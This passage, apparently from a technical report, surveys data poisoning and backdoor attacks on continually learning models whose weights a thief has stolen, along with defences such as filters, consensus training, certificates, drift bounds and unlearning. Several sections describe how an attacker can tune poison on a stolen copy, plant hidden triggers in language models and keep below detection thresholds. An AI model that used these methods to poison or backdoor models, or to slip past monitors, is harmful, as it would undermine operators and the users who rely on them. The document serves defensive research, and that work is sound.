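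A confidence threshold excludes pictures with uncertain predictions from training. Su and colleagues set it at 5% of the maximum entropy, which is about 0.115 for ten classes. A picture therefore passes if the model's predicted probability is split 98–2 between two classes, but not if it is split 97–3.

The second defence alters each picture at random and trains the model to give the altered version the same answer as the original. The alteration may disrupt noise that the attacker calculated for one exact picture.

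Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights that follows the live ones slowly:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × live weights

The averaged model produces the answers and guides the live model's training. If one update moves the live weights and they stay there, the average moves 0.1% of the way toward them at the next step and 63% of the way after 1,000 steps. Changes learned from honest data reach the average just as slowly.

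Restoration resets each weight to its release value with a probability of 1% at every step. After 100 steps, about 37% of the weights have never been reset. The resets erase the effects of old poisoned inputs, but also what the model learned from old clean inputs.

The table shows the percentage of other users' CIFAR-10-C pictures that the model got wrong under Su and colleagues' two attacks. A model that never adapts gets 43.8% wrong.

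| Defence | Confident errors | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and random alterations | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, alterations and averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

The threshold worked well against the uncertainty attack. But a model with only this defence did worse than one that never adapted when the attack used confident errors, which are designed to get past thresholds. Park and colleagues saw the same weakness in two published methods with confidence filters. Poisoned pictures made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards, because the model was confident about most of them. The poisoned pictures also had small gradients, so clipping would probably have done little.

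Randomly altering inputs brought the largest further improvement, but it may help a different attacker. In Hoang and colleagues' simulation, resubmitting a classifier's own mistakes made it collapse only if it trained on altered versions of its inputs.

Su and colleagues added weight averaging only after the first two defences, when there was little damage left to prevent, so the table doesn't show how well it works alone. Restoration helped by itself but added nothing to the other three.

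With the first three defences in place, the attacked model did about as well as Tent without an attack, which gets 19.7% wrong. The defences needn't reduce accuracy either, since CoTTA, which combines random alterations, averaging and restoration, got 16.5% wrong without an attack. But neither attack was designed to defeat alterations or averaging, and the attacker never simulated the model's training step. A thief who knew the update rule could practise on the copy with all the defences running, and look for poison that still works after random alterations and pushes the average steadily in one direction.

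Park and colleagues' results suggest that repeated poisoning can still harm a model that uses running averages. They tested a model that kept these averages in its normalisation layers, with 80% of the weight on past values. Poisoning one CIFAR-10-C batch for general damage raised the error rate to 21.7%, and poisoning every batch raised it to 28.8%.

### Finding a hidden signal in text

Language models present a different problem because poisoned text can look ordinary. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass screening.

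Checking what a text says doesn't help if the signal isn't in its meaning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested subliminal learning with paraphrases that were strictly checked to make sure they kept the original meaning. Training on text from a teacher that liked dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when it contradicted it. The paper suggests tracking where data comes from and testing the model that wrote it. That would help a company that trains on its own models' output, but the operator can't test a stolen copy running on a thief's computer.

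Some methods instead try to identify what a model would learn from a dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, which optimises text until it describes a dataset's hidden effect. The tests used 10,000 number lists in all, some from a teacher model with a preference for one animal and the rest unrelated. As the share of biased lists rose, SALVE began to name the animal at about the point where the data began to change a student model's preferences, which is the sensitivity an operator needs, at least for a simple preference.

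Mean-representation probes compare a model's average internal signals on two sets of data. Hadley and Gultepe ran a model on 512 number lists from a biased teacher and 512 from an unbiased one, then subtracted one set's average from the other's. They also averaged the training gradients, which lined up with the direction inside the network that represented the teacher's trait. But they already knew that direction, and they say they probably couldn't have identified the hidden signal without it. An operator who doesn't know the attacker's goal wouldn't know which direction to look for.

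Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tried to find the trait without knowing what it is. Their method, STIFLE, takes several datasets on different subjects from one teacher and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. If the teacher has a hidden trait, it should change the weights in much the same way every time, whereas the useful skills should vary from one dataset to another. STIFLE therefore calculates

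S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes differ between datasets.

Suppose only two directions in the weights matter, a trait and a skill, and four datasets move the weights along them by (0.9, 3), (0.9, 7), (1.1, 3) and (1.1, 7). The average movement is (1, 5), which is mostly skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4, and dividing the average by them gives (100, 1.25), which is almost entirely trait. The operator can then move the model further in that direction to see what the trait is, and remove the trait.

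In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, STIFLE recovered teachers' preferences for animals and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. However, it always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also misses traits that change the weights differently from one dataset to the next. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because such a trait wouldn't show up reliably in the student. This reasoning is weaker for a backdoor, which the attacker needs to work in only one situation.

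STIFLE also assumes that the operator knows which texts came from the same teacher. A thief could get around this by spreading texts over many accounts, or by training several copies that share the bad habit but differ in other ways. Pawlak and colleagues propose detecting a poisoned task from its task vector, the change that training on it makes to the weights. They assume the attacker knows nothing about the model, but a thief could calculate the task vector on the copy and adjust the poison until the vector looked normal.

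### Making several models agree

If only some sources of data are poisoned, an operator can train a separate model on each source and keep what the models have in common. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) does this one token at a time. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. If poison has raised one model's probability of "owl" from 1% to 20% while another model still assigns it 1%, the result is 1%. A useful word that both models assign 30% stays at 30%. The method then rescales the results to add up to 100%, and a final model can learn from the combined output.

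In a test with subliminal data, this kind of combination kept 86% of a habit of telling jokes, which the operator wanted, and left only about half a percentage point of extra preference for the teacher's preferred animal. Requiring agreement on whole answers also kept out most unwanted behaviour, but mainly because the system then often gave no answer.

This defence depends on how the operator divides the data, not on keeping the weights secret. An attacker can poison only one model if all their accounts fall into one group, but can teach every model the same habit if they have accounts in every group. The operator has to train and run several models, and loses useful lessons that appear in only one group's data.

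### When clean data strengthens the poison

Large amounts of clean data do not always dilute the poison. Cong and colleagues' image classifiers recovered as clean pictures arrived, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding clean data made a backdoor appear.

They instructed a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A student trained on the combined lists gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

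In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the data doesn't show which of them should trigger German. Clarke and colleagues think the model mostly links German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so they don't trigger the German. In the clean lists, the task appears without German, so the model links German to the name instead.

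They put this into a formula for the fraction of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c) )

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly the model resists changing what it associates with the task and with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises the result to 0.76, but adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at 0.03.

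The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German, and removing the names from every example also prevented the effect. However, the effect did not depend on a hidden signal in the text. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, 500 mislabelled pictures with a white patch in one corner made the patch work as a trigger on 9.8% of pictures of other digits. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures without the patch raised that share to 60.5%.

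Clarke and colleagues' clean examples never contained the trigger, so, like the ordinary ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, they did not contradict the poison. Most honest users would never use an attacker's trigger by chance either.

The poison had less effect when it was so diluted that a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. That would probably be the usual situation for one attacker on a very popular service. The attack also needed at least about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to work on the Qwen model.

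Changing the training method can prevent a model from learning a backdoor, but it is not a dependable defence. The students normally learned with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent on a smaller model, it never learned the German backdoor. But in another experiment, which taught a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century, plain gradient descent still passed on the habit, though without tying it to the trigger.

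Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from different places. They haven't tested this, and a thief could choose a trigger that the operator has no reason to remove, such as a common name. Their results also imply that training a spare model on the suspicious examples alone could show nothing wrong. The operator would need to train it on those examples mixed with the data that the live model will learn from, and test it with prompts that resemble the suspicious ones.

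## Can the worst possible damage be bounded by proof?

Testing a filter or training method shows only whether it stops the attacks researchers tried, and a thief can use a stolen copy to look for others. A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm that any attacker within stated bounds can do. It can cover an attacker who sees every weight of the live model at every step, in which case the age of the thief's copy doesn't matter. Margiotta and colleagues calculated where a model settles under one kind of label tampering, but a certificate must hold for every kind of poisoned input within its bounds.

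### Attackers who react

Most certificates apply to a static attacker, who alters a finite dataset before training starts. Bose and colleagues wanted a certificate for a dynamic attacker, who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned input in response.

The best-known static certificates use voting, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The operator splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and gives the answer that most of the models choose. One poisoned example can affect only the model that learned from it. Even if the attacker then controls that model's vote completely, k poisoned examples can't change the result as long as

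V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

where V₁ and V₂ are the numbers of votes for the two leading answers. If the vote is 300 to 200, 49 poisoned examples can't change it.

This argument doesn't depend on when the attacker chooses the poisoned examples, so it also covers an attacker who adapts as the model learns, provided that honest users' data stays the same. But it holds only up to a fixed total number of poisoned examples. A live model keeps receiving data, so a patient attacker will eventually exceed it.

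Other certificates depend on randomness, which the operator introduces by training on random samples of the data or adding noise. These guarantees normally assume that the attacker chooses the poison before the random draws, but an attacker who watches each update and then responds violates that assumption.

### A limit that holds at every step

Bose and colleagues limit the attacker's share of the data rather than the total amount of poisoned data. Each incoming input is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, as if a small fraction of users were hostile. The attacker sees the current weights and the full history, then picks any input from an allowed set, such as the inputs the operator's filter accepts. The other inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution of honest data.

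The next weights then depend only on the current weights and the new input, so the sequence of weights is a Markov process. Under suitable conditions, any fixed rule for choosing poisoned inputs leads to a stable long-run distribution, in which the weights keep changing but spend a fixed proportion of time at each setting. The attacker wants the rule whose long-run distribution gives the greatest average damage.

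This is a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The unknowns are the proportions of time the model spends at each setting of the weights while the attacker sends each possible input. The constraints are that one more update must leave the distribution of weights unchanged. There are infinitely many possible settings, so a computer can't solve the program directly.

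But every linear program has a dual, a companion problem that gives upper bounds on the answer. The dual here uses a function λ that assigns a number to each setting of the weights. If d(θ) is the damage at weights θ, and θ′ is the weights after the next update, the central theorem states that for any λ,

long-run average damage ≤ the largest possible value of d(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

E is the average over whether the next input is poisoned and over the honest data. The largest value is taken over all weights and all poisoned inputs the attacker may send.

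In a stable long run, λ has the same average before and after an update, so adding the change in λ to the damage doesn't alter the long-run average. The largest possible value of this sum is therefore a limit on the average damage. A bad choice of λ gives a valid limit that is too high to be useful, so the operator searches for the λ that gives the lowest limit.

Suppose that a model estimates an average by the rule

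θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz

The honest inputs average 0, the attacker supplies 5% of the inputs, and the filter rejects anything above 10. Let the damage be θ itself, the amount by which the estimate is too high. If λ is zero everywhere, the theorem says only that the average damage is at most 10, the highest value that the estimate can reach. Now let λ(θ) be θ/η. If the attacker sends a, the next input averages 0.05a, and the expression becomes

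θ + (1 − η)θ/η + 0.05a − θ/η = 0.05a

The weights have cancelled out, so seeing them doesn't help the attacker here. The largest allowed a is 10, which gives a limit of 0.5. An attacker who always sends 10 reaches that limit, so no lower one is possible. The learning rate has cancelled out too, so smaller steps delay the damage without reducing it.

The limit applies to the long-run average, not to every moment. With a learning rate of 0.1, three poisoned inputs in a row would raise the estimate from 0 to 2.71. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only a brief failure.

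### Learning well or resisting attack

The operator can lower the limit by changing the update rule, but this usually makes the model learn less well. One option is a penalty of strength σ that pulls the estimate towards zero:

θ′ = (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz

The estimate then settles at the average input divided by 1 + σ. With σ at 1, the attack shifts it by 0.25 instead of 0.5. But even without an attack, the estimate settles at 2 when the true average is 4.

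Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimise

ordinary loss + κ × certified limit

where κ is how much the operator cares about attacks. Since the operator doesn't know the future data, they average this over similar tasks. To prepare a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, for example, they tuned it on other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9.

Their classifiers learn by the same rule as the spam filter described earlier, except that every step also multiplies the old weights by 1 − ση. If no input is longer than 1, this shrinking keeps the length of w from exceeding 1/σ. The certificate for these classifiers replaces some parts of the problem with simpler approximations that can only raise the limit, so the limit may be higher than anything an attacker could achieve.

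The researchers computed certificates for poisoning rates of 1% to 5% on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. They attacked the classifiers by flipping labels and by using the current weights to calculate harmful inputs. The measured losses were always below the certified limits. The true worst case lies between the loss from the strongest attack and the certified limit. This gap may be partly due to weak attacks, since attacks planned many steps ahead did far more damage than greedy ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

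The experiments also tested a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. A fixed language model turned each answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model learned to score the list for helpfulness or correctness. Both the certificates and the attacks showed that badly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable. This test was the closest the experiments came to a chatbot that learns from its users, but the certificate covers only the scoring and doesn't limit what the chatbot would learn from those scores.

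The result of a test on averages of 20 numbers is harder to explain. Bose and colleagues report much smaller errors when the defence added random noise to every update. But the update is linear, so noise that averages zero can't weaken the attacker's influence, and it adds random error of its own. The noise should therefore increase the squared error against the best possible attacker. The reported improvement probably depends on the particular attacker in the simulation.

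Bose and colleagues leave certificates for deep networks to future work. Their framework also assumes that honest data doesn't depend on the model. That assumption fails for live training like Cursor's, where users react to what the model writes. If poison changes what the model writes, it also changes the honest feedback that comes next.

### When more clean data can't remove the error

In the averaging example, the error stays at 0.5 however long the model learns, because the attacker's share of the data stays the same. Hu and Duan examine when a continually learning model's error can instead shrink to zero as it learns more tasks. They treat the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses the poison to maximise the total error, and the defender tries to minimise it by choosing how strongly a penalty holds the weights near their previous values.

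| Tasks poisoned | Size of the changes | Pattern | Can the defender guarantee that the error disappears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady share | Limited | Consistent shift | No |
| A steady share | Unlimited | Shift or random noise | No |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Shift or random noise | Yes |
| A steady share | Limited | Random noise | Yes |

A one-weight model is enough to prove the first row. Its update has the form

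error after = c × error before + (1 − c) × (noise + attacker's shift)

where c, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answer is 5 and the attacker adds 1 to every label. A model that goes on learning settles at 6. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also keep the model from learning the right answer. The defender sees the same data as if the right answer were 6 and nobody had attacked, so no choice of c can separate the two cases.

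The proof for random noise relies on averaging over T tasks, which reduces the variance by a factor of at most T. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows in proportion to T, the two effects cancel and the error never disappears.

Both proofs let the attacker poison every task, although Hu and Duan summarize the result as holding for any steady proportion. A thief who controls only a small share of the data is in a much weaker position, and the proofs don't show that this thief would succeed. They also don't imply that the damage is large. In the one-weight example, the error is only as large as the attacker's shift, which a filter could limit.

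When the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the operator can try to spot them by how far each task moves the weights, though a clean task that corrects earlier poison might also move them far. Hu and Duan's defence compares two consecutive updates and subtracts the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is unusually high, the operator discards both updates and restores the weights that preceded them.

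They proved that, with suitable settings, the squared error in the weights is at most roughly proportional to

K² / T

where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number. Ten times as many tasks reduce the limit to a tenth, while doubling the number of poisoned tasks makes it four times as large. The proof covers an attacker who keeps each task's score just below the alarm threshold, as a thief with a copy might try to do. However, it applies only to linear models with altered labels, and it assumes that all the clean tasks have the same underlying right answer.

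In the experiments, the attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks out of 100. The defence found all ten both on CIFAR-100, where training updated only the network's last layer, and on CIFAR-10, where a small network learned from scratch. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely changed during the attack, so an operator watching only accuracy would probably have missed it.

Discarding updates doesn't help when nearly every task contains some poison. For poison that is limited random noise, Hu and Duan instead strengthen the penalty in the directions where noise would move the weights most. On CIFAR-100, this kept accuracy higher than an ordinary penalty did. A method that replays stored examples handled occasional shifts better than the ordinary penalty because the stored examples were clean, but it did much worse against constant noise.

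### Limits based on time

An attacker with many accounts can send far more poison than an operator expects, but can't send any of it before the attack begins. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore measures an attack by its duration and its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it started. Within limits on these two measures, the attacker can add or remove any number of examples.

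One defence trains a new model each month on recent data and takes a majority vote of the latest models. Suppose 24 models each learned from a different month's data. Twenty give the right answer, and the other four, all among the older ones, give the same wrong answer. An attack that began seven months ago can have changed at most seven votes, so the right answer still wins by at least 13 to 11. An attack that began eight months ago could produce a tie.

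Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines, which the models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, they could guarantee the answers for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6–9 months. The guarantees didn't cover most headlines, partly because the task was hard. A single model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time.

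Bose and colleagues classify this attacker as static. But the proof treats every model trained during the attack as lost, so it should also hold for an attacker who reacts, as long as honest data doesn't change in response.

Limits on the timing of the poisoning suit a theft fairly well, since the attacker can't use the copy to calculate poison before stealing it. But the operator needs dates that the attacker can't falsify. The defence also has to keep models trained on old data in the vote, which is a disadvantage when things change quickly. In the world news category, a single model trained on the latest month classified 59% of headlines correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest twelve months.

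### Certificates for neural networks

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) certify a single neural network without splitting the data. Their method calculates a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could give it, and updates the ranges at every training step. They assume the attacker knows everything about the training and can change up to n examples in each batch. Because the ranges allow for every possible choice of those examples, they also cover an attacker who chooses them after looking at the weights.

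If an attacker can submit arbitrary examples, the operator has to clip each example's gradient, or one example could move the weights without limit. Calculating the ranges of possible weights usually less than doubles the training time, but the ranges can quickly become much wider than necessary.

The one-weight model shows why the computed range can be much wider than the true one. Its weight starts at 2, every input is 3, and an attacker can set each label anywhere from 0 to 9. After one step, the weight is between 1.64 and 2.18. After ten steps, the true range is 0.27 to 2.86, but the method's simplest form of arithmetic gives −4.78 to 7.92. It calculates the lower end of each new range by combining the lowest possible weight with the gradient at the highest possible weight, although the model can't have both weights at once. The upper end has the same problem, and the errors accumulate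 with each step.

Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or less training. This kind of certificate would therefore stop being useful for a model that keeps learning, unless the operator regularly restarted the calculation from weights known to be clean.

Sosnin and colleagues make the calculation more exact by describing training as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also takes this approach. The approach avoids the false combinations, but no known method solves such problems quickly in general, so it is practical only for small models and short training runs.

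For language models, Ghitu and Wicker went back to voting. A language model writes one token at a time, and a change to one token can affect all the later ones, so their models vote on each token before any of them continues. Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between an attacker changing an answer and an attacker producing a particular harmful one. Suppose that 20 models cast 12 votes for A, 6 for B and 2 for a harmful answer, C. The attacker can make B win by switching four votes from A to B, but needs to switch six from A to C to make C win.

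In the largest test, each of 500 copies of a billion-parameter model learned from its own 100 examples of how to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the group choose a different tool. The group chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. But on a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the models ran one after another.

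The guarantees were much weaker for models that learned from people's preferences between answers. With 20 models and simple voting, in 86–95% of tests one poisoned example couldn't change the first token of the answer. With nine poisoned examples, this fell to 10–46%, and the guarantee covered half a token or less on average.

Voting can still help where no certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker used a published attack to poison 10% of the preference data, far more than any of their guarantees cover. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model in the worst case, and 5.7% of the time against the voting group.

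The 0.5% figure could mislead the operator of a large service. An attacker who poisons 250 of 500 models can always change the result, however much data each model learns from. If the operator trained 500 models on 50 million examples, the guarantee would still cover at most about 250 poisoned examples, or 0.0005% of the data. The operator could strengthen the guarantee by sending everything from one account to the same model. It would then hold up to a certain number of hostile accounts, however many examples each one sent.

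## What can an operator do before and after a theft?

Filters, robust training methods and certificates apply when the model learns from an input. An operator can also make the model harder to steal, limit how much each user contributes, test new versions before release, and keep the records needed to undo an attack.

### Protecting the weights and the training method

The best-known guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. It describes 38 routes of attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It also describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. A system at level 3 should stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers,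 and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Adaptive models make even the lower levels harder to reach. Level 2 requires the operator to keep weights only on servers, so a model that learns on its users' phones can't qualify. If an operator sends new weights to another company after every training step, as Cursor did, a thief could steal them from whichever receiving machine is least secure.

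*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the know-how behind AI systems, which would include an adaptive model's update rule. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it sits in code, documents and people's heads. Some of it is short enough to leak in a conversation. For example, a learning rate is a single number, and Cursor's simplified reward for Tab fits in a sentence. The weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them. The paper recommends dividing sensitive knowledge into compartments so that nobody has access to all of it. For an adaptive model, it would make sense to keep the weights and the details of the update rule in separate compartments, because a thief who has both can forecast updates much better than a thief with only one.

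Keeping the update rule secret makes a thief less accurate but may not stop them. Suppose the one-weight model has a weight of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, but the thief thinks the rate is 0.02. To move the weight to 1.5, they would calculate a label of about 1.83 for an input of 3. The live weight would move only to 1.75, half as far as they wanted but in the right direction. If the thief then sent the live model an input of 3, the output would be 5.25, and they could use it to work out the true learning rate. In a large network with many other users, the thief would need far more trials and might never find the exact rate.

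Keeping the data mix private hides from an attacker how many clean examples will counteract the poison. This helps less on obscure subjects, which have few clean examples anyway. The most useful secrets are probably those the operator can replace quickly after a theft. An operator can write new hidden tests or change a filter's threshold within days, but can't change an architecture that fast.

An operator can also make it harder for a thief to correct an old copy by limiting queries or returning only the predicted class. NIST warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits.

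### Limits on each account and records of each example

An operator can limit how much each account contributes to training, but the limit has to apply to each narrow kind of input. Suppose the operator uses a reward like Tab's, and fake approvals can keep the model making an unpopular kind of suggestion once they exceed 6.25% of the reactions to it. If honest users supply 1,000 of those reactions in a training round, the attacker needs 67, which could all come from one account. With a limit of five per account, the attacker needs 14 accounts. A limit on each account's total contribution might not help, because 67 reactions could be an ordinary day's use. New accounts also have to cost money or take time to open, or the attacker will open more.

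Differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, can turn this into a formal guarantee. The training program adds random noise so that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε requires more noise. For k examples the factor is

e^(kε)

Suppose training without poisoned examples has a 1% chance of producing a model that lets a particular scam through. Under differential privacy with ε at 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. A hundred could multiply it by up to about 22,000, which makes the guarantee worthless. If the operator counts everything from one account as a single example, the limit depends on the number of hostile accounts instead. But ε adds up over training rounds, so a model that learns from the same accounts every day gradually loses this protection. NIST says the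 noise can also make a model less accurate, and that operators often choose a large ε for this reason. The 2020 US census used 19.61, which allows a single record to change a probability by a factor of up to about 300 million.

For each training example, the operator should record who sent it, when it arrived, which version of the model the sender was using, and which update it went into. NIST recommends keeping records of where data came from and checking that nobody has altered it since. These measures can't show that an example was honest in the first place. They are mainly useful later, for tracing a fault in a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it, which NIST calls poison forensics.

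Attackers can also abuse data deletion. Privacy law may give users the right to have their data removed from a model, and some methods guarantee that little trace of it remains. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that users can craft data that is slow and compute-intensive to remove with such methods, then ask the operator to remove it.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Operators like Cursor test each new version before releasing it. If the tests are public, a thief can train the stolen copy on some poison, run the tests, and send the poison only if the copy passes. The operator therefore needs hidden test cases, and has to replace them if they leak. The tests should run on a frozen copy of the new version, because a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them rather than to be safe, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns.

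Tests on ordinary inputs usually reveal general damage to a model, but they can miss a narrow backdoor. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one ordinary input in a million. A test on 10,000 ordinary inputs has a 99% chance of not containing it. If the trigger did appear once, accuracy would fall by 0.01 percentage points, while chance alone moves the result by about 0.3 points for a model that is right 90% of the time.

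Some tools search for the trigger by looking for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer whatever else the input contains. NIST says most of them are designed to find a fixed pattern, so they would work poorly on triggers that depend on an input's meaning. NIST also cites a proof that a backdoor can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. For example, a filter might approve every message from one supplier because of a backdoor, or because it was trained on honest messages from that supplier.

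An operator can instead run a trusted earlier version alongside the new one and examine the inputs on which they disagree. This catches a backdoor only once somebody uses the trigger, but the operator doesn't have to guess the trigger beforehand. Learning from clean data also causes disagreements. If the two versions disagree on 1% of five million daily inputs, staff can't read all 50,000 cases and have to look for clusters of similar ones. The operator should also keep the same trusted version for a long time, or they could miss a gradual shift like the one in Churina and colleagues' experiments.

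These tests cover only the version the operator examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that evaluations of adaptive models therefore expire. It suggests stating how long an evaluation remains valid and setting drift bounds, which limit how far a model may move from the tested version before evaluators must retest it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* likewise argues that the risks are much worse when a model can drift without limit from its tested version.

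How well a drift bound works depends on how the operator measures distance. In the spam-filter example, three poisoned inputs moved the weights from (2, 0) to (2.12, −0.27), a distance of about 0.3, and got a spam message through. Thirteen ordinary spam messages with features (0.4, 0) would move the weights farther, to (2.52, 0), a distance of 0.52, but the filter would still catch the attacker's message. A limit of 0.3 would therefore allow the attack and interrupt ordinary learning. Measuring changes in the model's answers is usually more informative, but only for the inputs that the operator thinks to try.

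The Initiative also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a model learns in use, certifying the model continuously instead of approving it once, and separating the parts that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It says none of these ideas is fully developed. Separation alone may not be enough, since Nguyen and Nguyen's attack worked against models that changed only their normalisation layers. Another idea is to check the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 internal features make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, an operator could check those features after every update and might notice damage before the chatbot's answers changed. Researchers don't yet have good tools for tracking such features as a model learns.

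An operator also can't fully evaluate every version if it releases one every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that even periodic testing would take a lot of resources, and that harmful examples are harder to spot when they arrive one at a time than when someone uploads them as a complete dataset.

### What the thief still knows after each response

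The quickest response to a theft is to stop the model from learning. New poison then has no effect, although any earlier poison stays in the weights. But pausing stops the drift that makes the stolen copy outdated, so a thief with a recent copy can keep using it to prepare evasion attacks. The operator should keep recording inputs during the pause, because the recordings may identify the attacker and the model can learn from the honest inputs later.

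Returning to an earlier version removes everything the model has learned since, good and bad. The operator has to know which saved versions are clean, and should avoid the one the thief copied, because restoring it would make the thief's outdated copy exact again. A version from before the theft is safer if the thief took only one copy, though it may be very similar to the stolen one.

The operator can then remove suspect data and retrain from the clean version, which produces weights the thief has never seen. The thief still knows the architecture, roughly where the training started, and which poisoned inputs they sent. They can retrain their own copy in the same way, but without the honest users' data they can only approximate the result. The thief can also test whether the clean-up removed the poison's effect.

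Switching to different starting weights reduces the copy's usefulness most, but it can mean training a new model from scratch. The thief could no longer forecast individual updates, and would lose the close match between teacher and student that made subliminal learning work best. They could still prepare poison on the old copy as a rough surrogate model, much as Cong and colleagues attacked Tent with poison prepared on a different architecture. Attacks through ratings would work as before. If the operator switched to another public base model, the thief could download it too.

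### Can a model unlearn poison?

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effect of particular examples from a trained model. They call this machine unlearning. The simplest methods reverse the training step by changing the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted examples.

Suppose that the one-weight model starts at 2 and takes two training steps on an input of 3, one with the false label 0 and one with the correct label 9. Without the false label, the weight would have ended at 2.18. To undo the false label, the operator takes a training step on it in reverse, using the gradient at the current weight. The weight then ends at 2.22 if the false label came first and at 2.11 if it came second. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that, for models trained in stages, a method that uses only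 the gradients of the unwanted data and ignores the order of training can't always match a clean retraining. Adaptive models are especially exposed because they learn in a long series of stages.

Unlearning has also performed poorly against poison in experiments. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) conclude that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested the favourable case in which the operator has already found all the poison, and the results still varied a good deal with the type of attack. One method preserved a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not when removing 5,000.

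Operators will rarely find all the poison. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of it. Full retraining has the same weakness. Schoepf and Foster point out in *Potion* (2024) that the remaining poison can teach the new model the same backdoor. An operator who found 90% of 5,000 poisoned lists would miss 500, about as many as Clarke and colleagues' backdoor needed.

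Schoepf and Foster designed an unlearning method for operators who have found only some of the poison. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a way to look for the rest of the poison, in which the operator trains a separate model to learn the backdoor thoroughly and unlearn ordinary examples. Poisoned examples should then have a low loss and clean ones a high loss, but the two groups overlap, so the method can't separate them perfectly.

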